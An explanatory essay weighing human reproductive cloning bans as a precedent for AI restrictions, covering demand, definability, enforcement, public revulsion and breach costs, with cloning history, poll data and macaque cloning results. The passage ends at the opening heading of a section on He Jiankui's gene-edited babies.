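# Human cloning bans as a precedent for restricting specific AI capabilities

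## The cloning comparison and its four conditions

Human reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a near genetic copy of a living or dead person. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Many governments have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. People who want governments to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) cite this record as proof that societies can reject a powerful technology. Critics answer that cloning was unusually easy to reject because few people wanted clones, the forbidden act was narrow, it had to be done through clinics, and almost everyone found it repugnant. The cloning ban's usefulness as a precedent for a given AI restriction depends on how many of these conditions the restriction shares.

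### The argument from cloning

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, drew the comparison with human cloning in an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. Nobel laureates and other public figures had just called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and the interviewer asked whether regulation was still possible. Tegmark replied that people are wrong to think any technology promising profit and power must get built. He said anyone able to make a million clones of a person, and improve the DNA in the process, could earn a fortune, but scientists and the public discussed the idea in the 1970s, found it disgusting and feared losing control of the human species. Cloning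 was stigmatized and then banned, he said, and people don't meet human clones on the street today.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every profitable technology is inevitable. But Tegmark's conclusion, "we can do it again", follows only if AI resembles cloning in whatever made the refusal to clone humans last. The example is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Henry Greely, who directs Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, points out in *'A real mystery'* (2020) that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning. And part of the fortune Tegmark imagines comes from improving the DNA, which is a different technology. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, the opening chapter of an academic book on cloning, defines "pure cloning" as copying a person without modification and describes visions of it as fairly rare even in science fiction, where enhanced humans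 attract more interest.

Other writers had used the example before him. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024) listed human cloning among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing, along with human germ-line engineering (changes to DNA that pass to descendants), eugenics and advanced bioweapons. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) gave a longer list that included nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering. She guessed that all of them had substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics had held them back. She was struck that countries had barely pursued cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, even though both might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

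Dave Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* collects predictions that human cloning could not be stopped, many of them published in the technology magazine *WIRED* between 1997 and 2002. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human, wrote in 1998 that if he did not do it someone else would. A February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within twelve months. Karpf hears the same tone when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as good as people at nearly all tasks, as close to certain. But Karpf's explanation of why the cloning predictions failed limits the parallel. Cloning needed laboratories, public money and whole teams willing to risk their careers, and it had little of any of these, whereas the companies trying to build AGI have plenty of money and staff.

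### Barnett's objections

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, responded to an opponent who compared AGI to cloning. The opponent had claimed that if the world accepted extinction as the default result of AGI, a strong taboo would develop against building it, as one had against cloning, and governments would not need a police state to enforce it. Barnett granted that such a taboo might hold AI back for decades, but he thought it improbable for six reasons.

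He first said that several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AGI, and he doubted that this was ever true of cloning. The opponent replied only that eugenics had been popular in polite society until the Nazis, which concerns opinion more than investment.

Barnett next pointed out that people can copy software. His impression was that cloning one human might cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected that training an AGI would eventually cost about $1 million, and that nobody would need to train it again because the owner could copy it to other machines, so one rich person would have to succeed only once. The $1 million was a forecast for a time when computation is cheaper, so it is much more relevant to whether a ban could last for decades than to who could break one now. Barnett argued that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and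 that even a ban that raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 per cent might cause only a decade's delay.

He also thought the benefits of AGI, if it did what its makers wanted, were probably much greater than those of cloning and would arrive much sooner. Nobody in the exchange answered this point, but Grace's essay contains an answer. If a kind of AI would very probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is worth nothing to them, and nobody has an economic incentive to build it. She conceded that developers may be firmly mistaken about the danger, or may care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harms.

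Barnett observed that the chips that train AI also run video games, so an effective taboo would have to cover things that people consider harmless. His opponent replied that a ban need only cover very large concentrations of chips, at least at first. The limit would have to fall as better methods let developers train dangerous systems with less hardware, but he expected that by then governments would also have halted the development of faster chips, and that ordinary consumers would notice nothing for a long time.

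Barnett's last two objections concerned public attitudes. The first was that few people feel disgust at a program such as GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was then the most capable. The opponent thought they might once such models controlled robots that could do their jobs, which he guessed was a year or two off. Barnett also doubted that the whole world would ever agree that AI threatens human existence, since the arguments are speculative and even a system with bad aims would seem well behaved in the short term. The opponent conceded that this was a massive problem, like asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before Covid deaths had begun to mount. His concession matters because his original claim assumed that the world already accepted the danger. The two men disagreed more about whether a taboo would form than about what it could do.

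In the essay that started the exchange, Barnett gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal limits delaying advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He cited cloning there too, as a warning about a moratorium that had become an indefinite ban.

He later joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, as Fortune reported. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* makes a broader version of the objection. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, and it raises the worldwide halt to human cloning as the obvious counterexample but denies that the halt shows much control. According to the supporting argument, which Luke Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*, restraint is easy when a technology has substitutes, as nuclear power has coal and gas, but fails when a technology has unique and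 overwhelming advantages, as nuclear weapons do. Cloning therefore proves little, because a country that refuses it loses almost nothing. Drago objects that nobody could ever refute this thesis, because its defenders can dismiss any technology people decline to build as unimportant. His objection weakens the claim that technology follows a fixed course, but not the more modest point that a country would lose far more by refusing AI than by refusing cloning.

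### What the terms mean

In nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep, a technician replaces an egg cell's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. A chemical or an electric pulse then starts the egg dividing. The resulting embryo has almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. Dolly took 277 attempts. When the cells are human, placing the embryo in a uterus to produce a child is called reproductive cloning. Research cloning means making the embryo for laboratory use, typically to obtain stem cells, and never implanting it.

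American legislators have disagreed over that line for years. According to The New Atlantis (2015), a journal on technology and ethics, bills with mainly Republican support would have outlawed cloning for either purpose. Bills with mainly Democratic support would have outlawed only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus. Critics called these "clone-and-kill" laws because they left no legal way for the embryos to survive. Neither kind of bill had received enough votes to pass.

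Even the narrower prohibition is tricky to draft. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes a proposal by the bioethicist Bernard Lo and colleagues, who thought that limited policies could not keep up with new techniques for making embryo-like cells. They recommended a ban on implanting in a human or animal uterus anything that can grow into a whole organism and is genetically almost identical to a person, living or dead. The ban would apply to that one physical step, regardless of the laboratory method used.

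For AI, the hardest cases involve general-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job, such as playing Go. A developer trains a general-purpose model once, on a very large body of data, and people then use it for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Aguirre put the figure for GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ and estimated that the largest training runs had grown 100-million-fold in ten years. More compute has reliably produced more capable models, so some proposals limit compute as a stand-in for ability.

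Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Many companies keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Aguirre notes that building on an existing model can take considerably less computation than training one from scratch.

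### Five questions for any ban

Critics attribute the cloning ban's success to four conditions, each of which can be checked for any other prohibition. Barnett's point about copying adds a fifth to check.

| Condition | Question to put to a ban | Barnett's objection in the case of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | How many people want the forbidden thing, and how much would they gain from it? | Rich companies already pursue it, and the payoff is large and near |
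| Identifiable act | Can a court or inspector tell the forbidden step apart from lawful work? | The underlying technology also serves harmless products |
| Enforcement points | Must the act pass through a place, firm or profession where someone can stop it? | Training will in time be cheap enough for one rich person |
| Shared revulsion | Does nearly everyone find the act repugnant, including those able to commit it? | Software arouses little disgust, and agreement on the danger is unlikely |
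| Cost of one breach | How much harm does a single successful violation do? | The owner of one trained system can copy it without limit |

These questions need separate answers, because many people may want something that most others find repugnant, and a law may precisely describe an act that no inspector or professional body ever sees.

A ban can tolerate more breaches if each one does limited harm. A doctor who secretly cloned a child would gravely wrong that child and perhaps the mother, but the ban would still protect everyone else, so it could fail once a decade and be worth having. If someone builds a forbidden AI system and releases its weights, everybody has access to it from then on, and the ban stops working altogether, even if it had worked for nine years. Some AI offences are closer to the cloning case because they harm only the people one offender targets.

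### Three kinds of prohibition

An application ban forbids using AI for a stated purpose, whatever the system can do. The European Union, for instance, forbids employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A capability ban forbids a system from having, or giving its users, a stated ability. An example would be a rule that no model on the market may be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A development ban forbids building a class of system or carrying out a kind of research. The American cloning bills divide in a similar way. A law against implanting cloned embryos leaves the technique itself lawful, as an application ban does, while a law against making such embryos is closer to a development ban.

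Aguirre proposes a development ban, with an indefinite hard limit on the total computation used to train any one neural network (the type of program behind current AI), a second limit on how fast the network runs, and hardware security features to verify both. These limits are attractive because "superintelligence" is hard to define in a statute, whereas an inspector can in principle count operations. But a fixed limit goes out of date. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, in computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If that rate held for general-purpose models, five years would bring between six and seven halvings. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would then take about 10²³, and regulators would have to cut the limit a hundredfold to keep banning it.

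### What such comparisons can show

Michael Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found governance most likely to work where the people concerned share norms about the technology and where regulators can control something physical, such as uranium, cell cultures or patients. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and American export controls on it failed to stop determined users while harming American firms. Vermeer expects similar trouble with any rule that depends on controlling the spread of model weights. He allows that governments can usually find something physical to regulate, but that may not help if people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

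He also doubts that a moratorium on AI research can succeed without agreement on the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, the industry and many of the signatories ignored it. He thinks an incident that made the danger plain to the public might change the outcome. He mentions reproductive cloning only in passing, as a case where international governance never took hold because countries could not agree on the ethics. Tegmark counts the same case as a success because he looks at the number of clones. Both can be right, which suggests that something other than a binding world agreement prevented human clones.

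Vermeer acknowledges the limits of his method, quoting the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's line that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". He also argues that AI is many technologies, and that a model of governance that suits one may not suit another. That is a good reason to test AI prohibitions one by one against the cloning record before drawing conclusions about AI as a whole.

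The cloning story can also support the opposite advice. In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, a 2023 commentary in The Hill, Christopher Caine and David Beier recall the alarm that followed Dolly and urge lawmakers not to overregulate AI. Caine runs a think tank on business, and Beier is a venture capitalist and former executive at the biotechnology companies Amgen and Genentech. They cite biotechnology in Massachusetts, where they say Senator Ted Kennedy stepped in to prevent excessive rules and the industry went on to lead the discovery of new medicines. Beier's career in that industry is a reason for some caution about this account, though it does not make the history false. Neither man discusses the ban on cloning people, and the medicines they praise came from the much larger field of research around it, which stayed legal.

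## The human cloning ban: why it has held

Tegmark dates the public rejection of human cloning to the 1970s. People did argue about it then, and James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, warned about human clones in *The Atlantic* in 1971, but most of the restrictions came after Dolly. Herzog and Parson (2016) examined twelve moratoria in science and diplomacy in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, and their history of the cloning moratorium begins in 1997. The biomedical pauses they date to the 1970s covered fetal research and recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Tegmark may be confusing the recombinant DNA pause with cloning. That pause began much as he describes, with scientists alarmed by their own work, but it lasted only from July 1974 to February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar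 in California agreed to replace it with safety rules for nearly all the experiments.

The cloning moratorium took shape much faster than the 1970s debate would suggest. Ten days after the Dolly announcement, President Clinton barred federal money from human cloning and asked privately funded researchers to hold off. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, the American industry's lobby, agreed at once and urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also ban useful work on copying cells. Several scientific societies adopted their own five-year moratoria. Herzog and Parson think these promises calmed the public and helped head off stricter rules. The promises were also easy for biotechnology companies to make, since few of them wanted to sell human cloning and they could still use the technique for other work.

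### Demand for clones and the market in pets

Some people wanted to clone humans. In *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning* (2002), the legal scholar Alexander Capron noted that several doctors and scientists had publicly said they were trying to make cloned babies. That December Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced the child or a DNA test. Capron thought very few people would need cloning to have a genetically related child. Almost everyone else can use ordinary fertility treatment. A grieving parent who cloned a dead child would get a different child who looked similar.

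Polls give only a rough ceiling on the size of this market. Gallup's *Cloning*, a record of its American surveys on the subject, shows that 9 per cent called cloning humans morally acceptable in May 2026, equivalent to more than 20 million adults. Most of them presumably don't want to clone anybody, but if one in ten thousand did, that would be over 2,000 customers, enough for a small business charging very high prices.

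Pet owners already support such a business. ViaGen Pets & Equine, a Texas company, clones dogs, cats and horses for tens of thousands of dollars each and also takes scientific commissions. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (2025) describes one of them. A San Diego zoo's cell bank sent the company frozen cells from a Przewalski's horse, a rare wild species. The company removed the nuclei from domestic horse eggs, fused the eggs with the cells, and placed the 11 resulting embryos in 11 mares.

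Pet cloning became an industry even though most of the public opposed it. When Gallup asked about cloning pets, 15 per cent were in favour and 82 per cent against, close to the 8 and 90 per cent it found for cloning meant to produce a human birth. Disapproval alone therefore cannot explain why human cloning did not become an industry too. A vet can clone a dog without breaking the law or losing his licence, and the failed pregnancies occur in animals. Demand for human clones was small, but nobody knows how large it would have been if reputable clinics had offered them.

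### The forbidden act

A law against cloning has to define it. The obvious definition is nuclear transfer, the method that made Dolly, and many laws used it. Biologists then found another method, which starts by reprogramming ordinary body cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) that behave like the cells of an early embryo. In 2009, teams in the United States and China announced mice grown entirely from iPS cells.

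*Time to Reconsider Stem Cell Induction Strategies* (2012) explains the technique, called tetraploid complementation. A researcher doubles the chromosomes of an early mouse embryo, giving each cell four sets instead of two. Such an embryo can form a placenta but hardly any of the animal's body. The researcher then injects iPS cells, which form the body, and the resulting pup is a copy of the animal that supplied the original skin or blood cell. The technique does not transfer a nucleus into an egg, so a statute that defines cloning as nuclear transfer would not cover it.

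The mouse teams said that nobody should use the method in human reproduction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Live mice and sperm-both from stem cells-create new social and ethical challenges*. *Cloning Mice and Men* (2010), by Lo, Kwok, Gates and colleagues, called for professional standards and laws to forbid human reproductive cloning by any method. It compared existing policies and found that some covered nuclear transfer, while others covered the creation of genetically identical people, "asexual reproduction" or the placing of cloned cells in a uterus.

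A court can check both elements of the proposed ban on implanting a near copy of any person, living or dead. Whether a doctor placed something in a uterus is a question of fact, and a DNA test settles whether a child is a near copy of someone. Chinese researchers tested their cloned monkeys by comparing 29 short repeating stretches of DNA, and found that every clone matched the donor animal and none matched its surrogate mother. The same kind of test would let prosecutors convict a cloner years after the birth, unless the defence could explain the match by identical twinning.

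Britain instead defined which embryos may be implanted. Its Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Parliament later replaced this with a rule that clinics may implant only a "permitted embryo", one that comes from an egg and a sperm and to which nobody has added outside cells. This rule doesn't need updating each time a biologist invents another way to make an embryo, but it does need a regulator who knows what clinics are implanting.

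Both broad and narrow wordings of the ban had opponents. People who opposed all cloning accused researchers of disguising it with euphemisms. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* lists several, including "nuclear transplantation to produce stem cells", and argues that all cloning is reproductive because it makes an embryo. On the other side, drug companies and medical groups fought a 1998 Senate bill that would have criminalised any use of nuclear transfer to make human embryos, and senators who shared their worries blocked it. Herzog and Parson see a general dilemma in which a broad ban stops valuable research and a narrow one becomes little more than symbolic as techniques change. Lo's group avoided much of this dilemma by focusing on implantation, which reproductive cloners need and stem-cell researchers don't.

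Lo and his colleagues also wanted the ban to be hard to lift. Clinton's bioethics commission had recommended a law that would last only three to five years, but Lo's group preferred an indefinite ban, the Center for Genetics and Society reported. They said a legislature should end it only after persuasive evidence of safety, wide public agreement and a full debate. They did not want cloning to become legal simply because a law had expired.

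The iPS route remains theoretical for people. *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)* (2019) reports that ordinary human iPS cells resemble a later stage of mouse development and have little ability to build a whole animal. Researchers can push them back towards an earlier state, but it is unclear how well the cells would then perform.

### Clinics and an untested claim of authority

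A would-be cloner needs eggs, a laboratory that can culture embryos and someone to put them into a uterus, all of which fertility clinics have. In Britain a clinic must hold a licence from a national regulator to handle embryos, so a doctor who cloned a patient would risk losing his practice as well as going to prison. The United States has no such licensing system. Capron called its fertility business entrepreneurial and largely unregulated, and pointed out that clinics had already misappropriated patients' embryos.

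There is no federal ban either. After Richard Seed announced his plans, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical products, declared in 1998 that it had authority over human cloning and that any attempt without its permission would be illegal. Congress had not given it that authority explicitly, but Herzog and Parson found 18 years later that nobody had challenged the claim. More than a dozen states have their own bans, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Time for the US to Ban Human Reproductive Cloning*, but a cloner could avoid those by going to a state without one.

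A rule can restrain people without any court confirming it. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, describes how English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A similar false belief could deter cloning. The 2019 review of iPS cells wrongly says that human reproductive cloning is illegal and punishable worldwide, and a researcher who believes this has reason not to try it. A decent chance that the FDA would win in court is also enough to keep investors away from a product with few buyers.

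### What a secret attempt would take

Monkey experiments are the best available guide to how many people a cloner would have to involve. *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018) describes the first primates cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Researchers in Shanghai placed embryos made with cells from a monkey fetus in 21 surrogate mothers, confirmed 6 pregnancies and obtained 2 healthy babies, a success rate of 9.5 per cent per surrogate.

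If human cloning worked equally well, each woman would have a 2/21 chance of a healthy baby, and the chance that *n* women produce at least one would be 1 − (19/21)ⁿ. This passes 50 per cent at 7 women and 95 per cent at 30. A cloner could succeed with the first woman, but anyone who had promised a client a child would have to plan for about 30.

A client who wanted a copy of himself would supply adult cells, so the figures for fetal cells may overstate the method's success rate. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019), from the same laboratory, used skin cells from a young adult male and produced five cloned monkeys from 65 surrogates. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the laboratory got only one live birth from 96 surrogates with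 the closely related rhesus monkey, and that infant died within a day. The researchers then tried to fix the defective placentas that seemed to be killing the clones. They took the cells that would form the body from a cloned embryo and put them inside the outer shell of an embryo made by ordinary fertilisation, because that shell grows into the placenta. Seven surrogates carried these composite embryos, and one healthy male survived for more than two years.

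| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnant | Surviving young | Women for an even chance of one child | Women for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab-eating macaque, fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| Crab-eating macaque, young adult's cells, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 38 |
| Rhesus, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 0 | 23 or more | 96 or more |
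| Rhesus, replacement placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The last two columns apply the same formula to each experiment. For the rhesus failures, they use a success rate of about 3 per cent, the highest that is still plausible after 96 failures in a row. The 80 embryos in the first row follow from the 2.5 per cent live-birth rate that Liao and colleagues give for that work. The bottom row is based on a single birth, so its figures could be much too high or much too low.

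These numbers probably understate the difficulty of cloning a human. The Shanghai team put about four embryos into each surrogate in 2018 and five in 2019. A clinic that did this to women would risk dangerous multiple pregnancies. If it transferred one embryo at a time, a 2.5 per cent success rate would mean an average of 40 transfers for each birth, and about 120 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Each woman could undergo several transfers, which would reduce the number of women needed but take years. The clinic would also have to recruit egg donors, because 40 embryos need at least 40 eggs, and many more if some eggs fail.

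A cloner would find it hard to hide the losses from the surrogates. At the 2018 rate, 30 surrogates would have about nine pregnancies, and around six of those would end without a healthy baby. If each surrogate had just a 5 per cent chance of going to a journalist or the police, the chance that at least one did so would be 79 per cent. With seven surrogates, it would be 30 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, and the cloner might pay the women to stay silent, but a low success rate would still force the cloner to trust many people.

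Inspectors would help less with detection than this may suggest. Miscarriages are common after fertility treatment, and no scan can show that a fetus is a clone. The authorities would most likely learn of a cloning attempt from a participant. If researchers ever raised the success rate to that of ordinary fertility treatment, a cloner would need only a handful of women, and much of the protection that now comes from cloning's high failure rate would be gone.

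### Disgust that has not faded

Americans have become more permissive on most of the moral questions Gallup asks each year, but their view of human cloning has barely changed. In 2001, 7 per cent called it morally acceptable and 88 per cent morally wrong. In May 2026 the figures were 9 and 86. The acceptable share peaked at 16 per cent in May 2018, three months after the macaque paper appeared, and then declined. These polls have sampling errors of a few points, so the peak may mean little.

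In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026), cloning humans and extramarital affairs are the two least accepted of 20 behaviours. Republicans and Democrats agree about cloning humans, while they are 55 points apart on abortion. Familiarity with cloned pets has not made people more accepting of cloning, as acceptance of cloning animals fell from 34 to 27 per cent in a year, a record low.

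Disgust at cloned people doesn't extend to all related research. Gallup found in 2026 that 59 per cent of Americans accepted medical research on stem cells from human embryos. Asked to choose in January 2003, 59 per cent wanted a complete ban on human cloning, 34 per cent wanted a ban with an exception for research, and only 4 per cent wanted no ban. So the public largely agreed on banning cloned babies but was divided over cloning for research.

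Most of the people able to clone a human share the public's opposition to it. Every scientific and medical organisation that has adopted a policy on reproductive cloning opposes it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Capron was struck that leaders in medicine and science, who rarely want to outlaw any technology, backed criminal penalties for this one. Seed and Clonaid were exceptions. The President's Council on Bioethics, in a 2002 passage quoted in *Reproductive Cloning* (2006), described a consensus, "though not universal", that an attempt at that time would be irresponsible and immoral. That judgement was limited to the time, and some of the opposition could weaken if cloning became safer, because it was based on the danger.

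### Danger as a rival explanation

Perhaps none of this mattered much, and people have refrained from cloning humans simply because cloning usually goes wrong. Results in animals support that explanation. By September 2001, Capron reported, researchers worldwide had used 31,007 eggs from sheep, cows, goats, pigs and mice to make 9,391 embryos, and had obtained 267 live births, or one for every 116 eggs. Many of the newborns had crippling or lethal abnormalities, and some of the surrogate mothers died. Doctors could not screen out the bad embryos, because the faults lay in which genes were switched on, and some of those genes do nothing until later in development. In 2024, Liao and colleagues still put the live-birth rate at 1 to 3 per cent for most cloned mammals and 5 to 20 per cent for cattle.

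Cloning human cells proved even harder. Scientists tried for more than a decade to get stem cells from cloned human embryos before a team in Oregon succeeded in 2013 (Cussins 2013, *Cloning-Derived Stem Cells Raise Policy Questions*). Anyone who tried to clone a person in those years would probably have failed, whether or not it was legal. Most countries have no ban, yet no confirmed human clone has been born in any of them, which is hard to explain if laws are the main reason no one has been cloned.

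Danger only partly explains why the ban has held. Horse breeders and pet owners pay for cloning despite failure rates that would be unacceptable in human pregnancies. Those rates deter human cloning only because people think it monstrous to cause dozens of lost pregnancies, and perhaps a dying child, in order to copy somebody. Capron argued that doctors may try a desperate experiment on a patient who would otherwise die, but cloning has no such patient to save, because the clone doesn't exist until the experiment creates him.

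The ban also prevents human cloning from becoming safer. Lo's proposed conditions for lifting it include persuasive evidence of safety, but nobody can show that human cloning is safe without trying it on women and children. Animal research, such as the work on the replacement placenta, can supply some of that evidence but not the final part. If cloning stays dangerous because nobody may practise it, it will look in hindsight as though the technology never worked.

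Maas warns about this kind of hindsight. Failures of arms control are well remembered, he argues, while weapons and machines that nobody built appear only in footnotes, so historians undercount restraint. When they do notice a case, they tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that everyone would otherwise have raced to build it. He accepts that this is sometimes true, but he also finds cases where the cause was a treaty, public pressure, bureaucratic infighting or political instability. His examples do not include cloning, but his warning applies both to campaigners, who are tempted to credit the taboo for all of the restraint, and to sceptics, who are tempted to credit the failure rate of cloning.

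He lists features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own, and cloning has only some of them. Public aversion was strong, and a healthy human clone would have taken a long time to develop and had doubtful benefits. But his list also includes a lack of profitable uses along the way and control by a single institution. Cloning had profitable uses in livestock and pets, and laboratories all over the world could do it. He thinks AI has the features on his list weakly or not at all.

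Herzog and Parson expected the cloning moratorium to be fragile. In explaining why, they distinguish three types of moratorium by purpose. A risk-management moratorium buys time to assess a danger and write safety rules, as the gene-splicing pause did. A principled-conflict moratorium marks a truce or partial victory in a dispute over something one side thinks is wrong regardless of its risks. A bargaining moratorium stops states from provoking each other while they negotiate, as the pauses in nuclear testing did.

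Cloning mixes the risk and principle types. Most opponents thought it was wrong in itself. Clinton's commission also called it morally unacceptable, but mainly because of the physical risk to the child, since its members could not agree on the ethics. Herzog and Parson warned that if cloning became safer, the official reason for the moratorium would disappear while the public's moral objection remained, and the postponed conflict would break out.

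Ten years later it has not broken out. Monkeys have been cloned, the sort of advance they had in mind, and neither American opinion nor the professional consensus has shifted much. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since even the best monkey results would make a human attempt indefensible on safety grounds alone. The real test would be a method about as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. Human cloning has also been technically plausible for only about 13 years, counting from 2013, when cloned human embryos first yielded stem cells, and in that time the law and the taboo have only had to prevent an unattractive offence.

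### A norm without a world treaty

Governments tried and failed to write a global convention against reproductive cloning. Hardly any of them defended cloning babies, but they disagreed over whether the text should also forbid research cloning, the same dispute that had stalled Congress. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A 1998 protocol to a European convention is binding, but only on the countries that join it.

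National laws filled part of the gap. The Center for Genetics and Society counted 58 countries with a ban in about 2009 and some 60 in a later tally, so the spread of bans had nearly stopped with well over a hundred countries still without one. The lack of a treaty has done little visible harm. States need treaties most when each fears that a rival will gain by cheating. No government seems to have believed that a rival's cloned children would threaten it, so a country lost nothing by banning cloning when its neighbour did not.

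### Capron's argument for banning the earlier step

In 2002 Capron argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would not work. The laboratory procedure is identical for research and reproduction until the embryo is about five days old, when someone either takes it apart for stem cells or transfers it to a woman's uterus. He wrote that if laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, attempts at cloned babies would follow. He compared this to gun control, since murder is already a crime but plentiful guns still make it more likely.

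He thought cloners who lacked the skill to make embryos might get them from research laboratories by theft or collusion, and that published research would teach them how to make their own. He also thought a woman who had donated her cells for research might change her mind and claim a constitutional right to carry her own cloned embryo, and he was not sure that every judge would refuse her. Once she was pregnant, the ban would be unenforceable, because no court would order an abortion.

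He therefore proposed a moratorium of three to seven years on making cloned human embryos for any purpose, with an automatic review or expiry date. In that time governments could regulate the fertility business and perhaps license secure laboratories. He also thought only a moratorium, which gave each side something, could get through Congress. The House had passed a total ban by 265 to 162 in July 2001, but the Senate was unlikely to follow, and the researchers' preferred bill could not satisfy opponents of abortion.

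Congress deadlocked, as he had forecast, and adopted neither his compromise nor any alternative. But his main prediction was wrong. Research cloning stayed legal under federal law, and the Oregon team succeeded in 2013. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Development in cloning research underscores need for US to prohibit reproductive cloning* describes how another group later made stem cells from cloned embryos using cells from two adult men. Campaigners again warned of a rogue fertility doctor, but no cloned baby has appeared, and no laboratory is known to have leaked an embryo.

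Several things that Capron could not have known in 2002 help explain why the ban has held. Cloned human embryos stayed scarce for over a decade, and by then many laboratories had given up on cloning because iPS cells let researchers make patient-matched cells without eggs. Capron had raised the possibility that personalized treatments would consume millions of eggs, but that industry never developed. Anyone stealing embryos to produce a cloned baby would also have needed about 40 for each healthy birth, at the success rate seen in macaques, as well as women to carry them.

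He might have been proved right if cloned embryos had become plentiful and easy to bring to term. Legislators could leave the creation of embryos legal because the last step, pregnancy, was slow, apparent to the woman and hard to repeat in secret. A ban on only the last step is much harder to enforce when that step is quick and private.

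## Gene-edited babies: a similar ban that was broken

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm to produce a child who can pass the change on. It is the closest comparison with reproductive cloning because it needs the same fertility clinics and professions, and many countries forbid it under similar rules. But it has a medical purpose that many people support, and it is easier to do than cloning. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced that he had done it.

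Most governments treat edited embryos much like cloned ones, with far stricter rules on pregnancy than on laboratory work. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries. Eleven, including China, Britain and the United States, allowed scientists to edit embryos that stay in the laboratory. None allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and 70 had clear policies against it.

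### A cheap tool and soft rules

The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the cell's own repairs alter the gene there. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) called it "cheap and easy to deploy". CRISPR appeared in about 2012, and by 2015 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had used it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Organisers of an international summit that December supported such laboratory work but opposed making edited babies until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. In February 2017 the American national academies went a little further and suggested that governments might one day allow edited babies, under strict oversight, to prevent certain serious diseases. The earliest documents from He Jiankui's trial date from March 2017.

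China already had rules against what he planned. In 2003, after a team reported a pregnancy achieved by transferring nuclei between eggs, the health ministry issued guidelines that barred fertility clinics from treating infertility with nuclear transfer or gene editing, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. The ministry certified and monitored the clinics, but its guidelines had less force than a statute. Separate guidelines on embryo research, issued the same year, prohibited human cloning and the implantation of edited embryos. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that these weren't binding either.

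### What He Jiankui did

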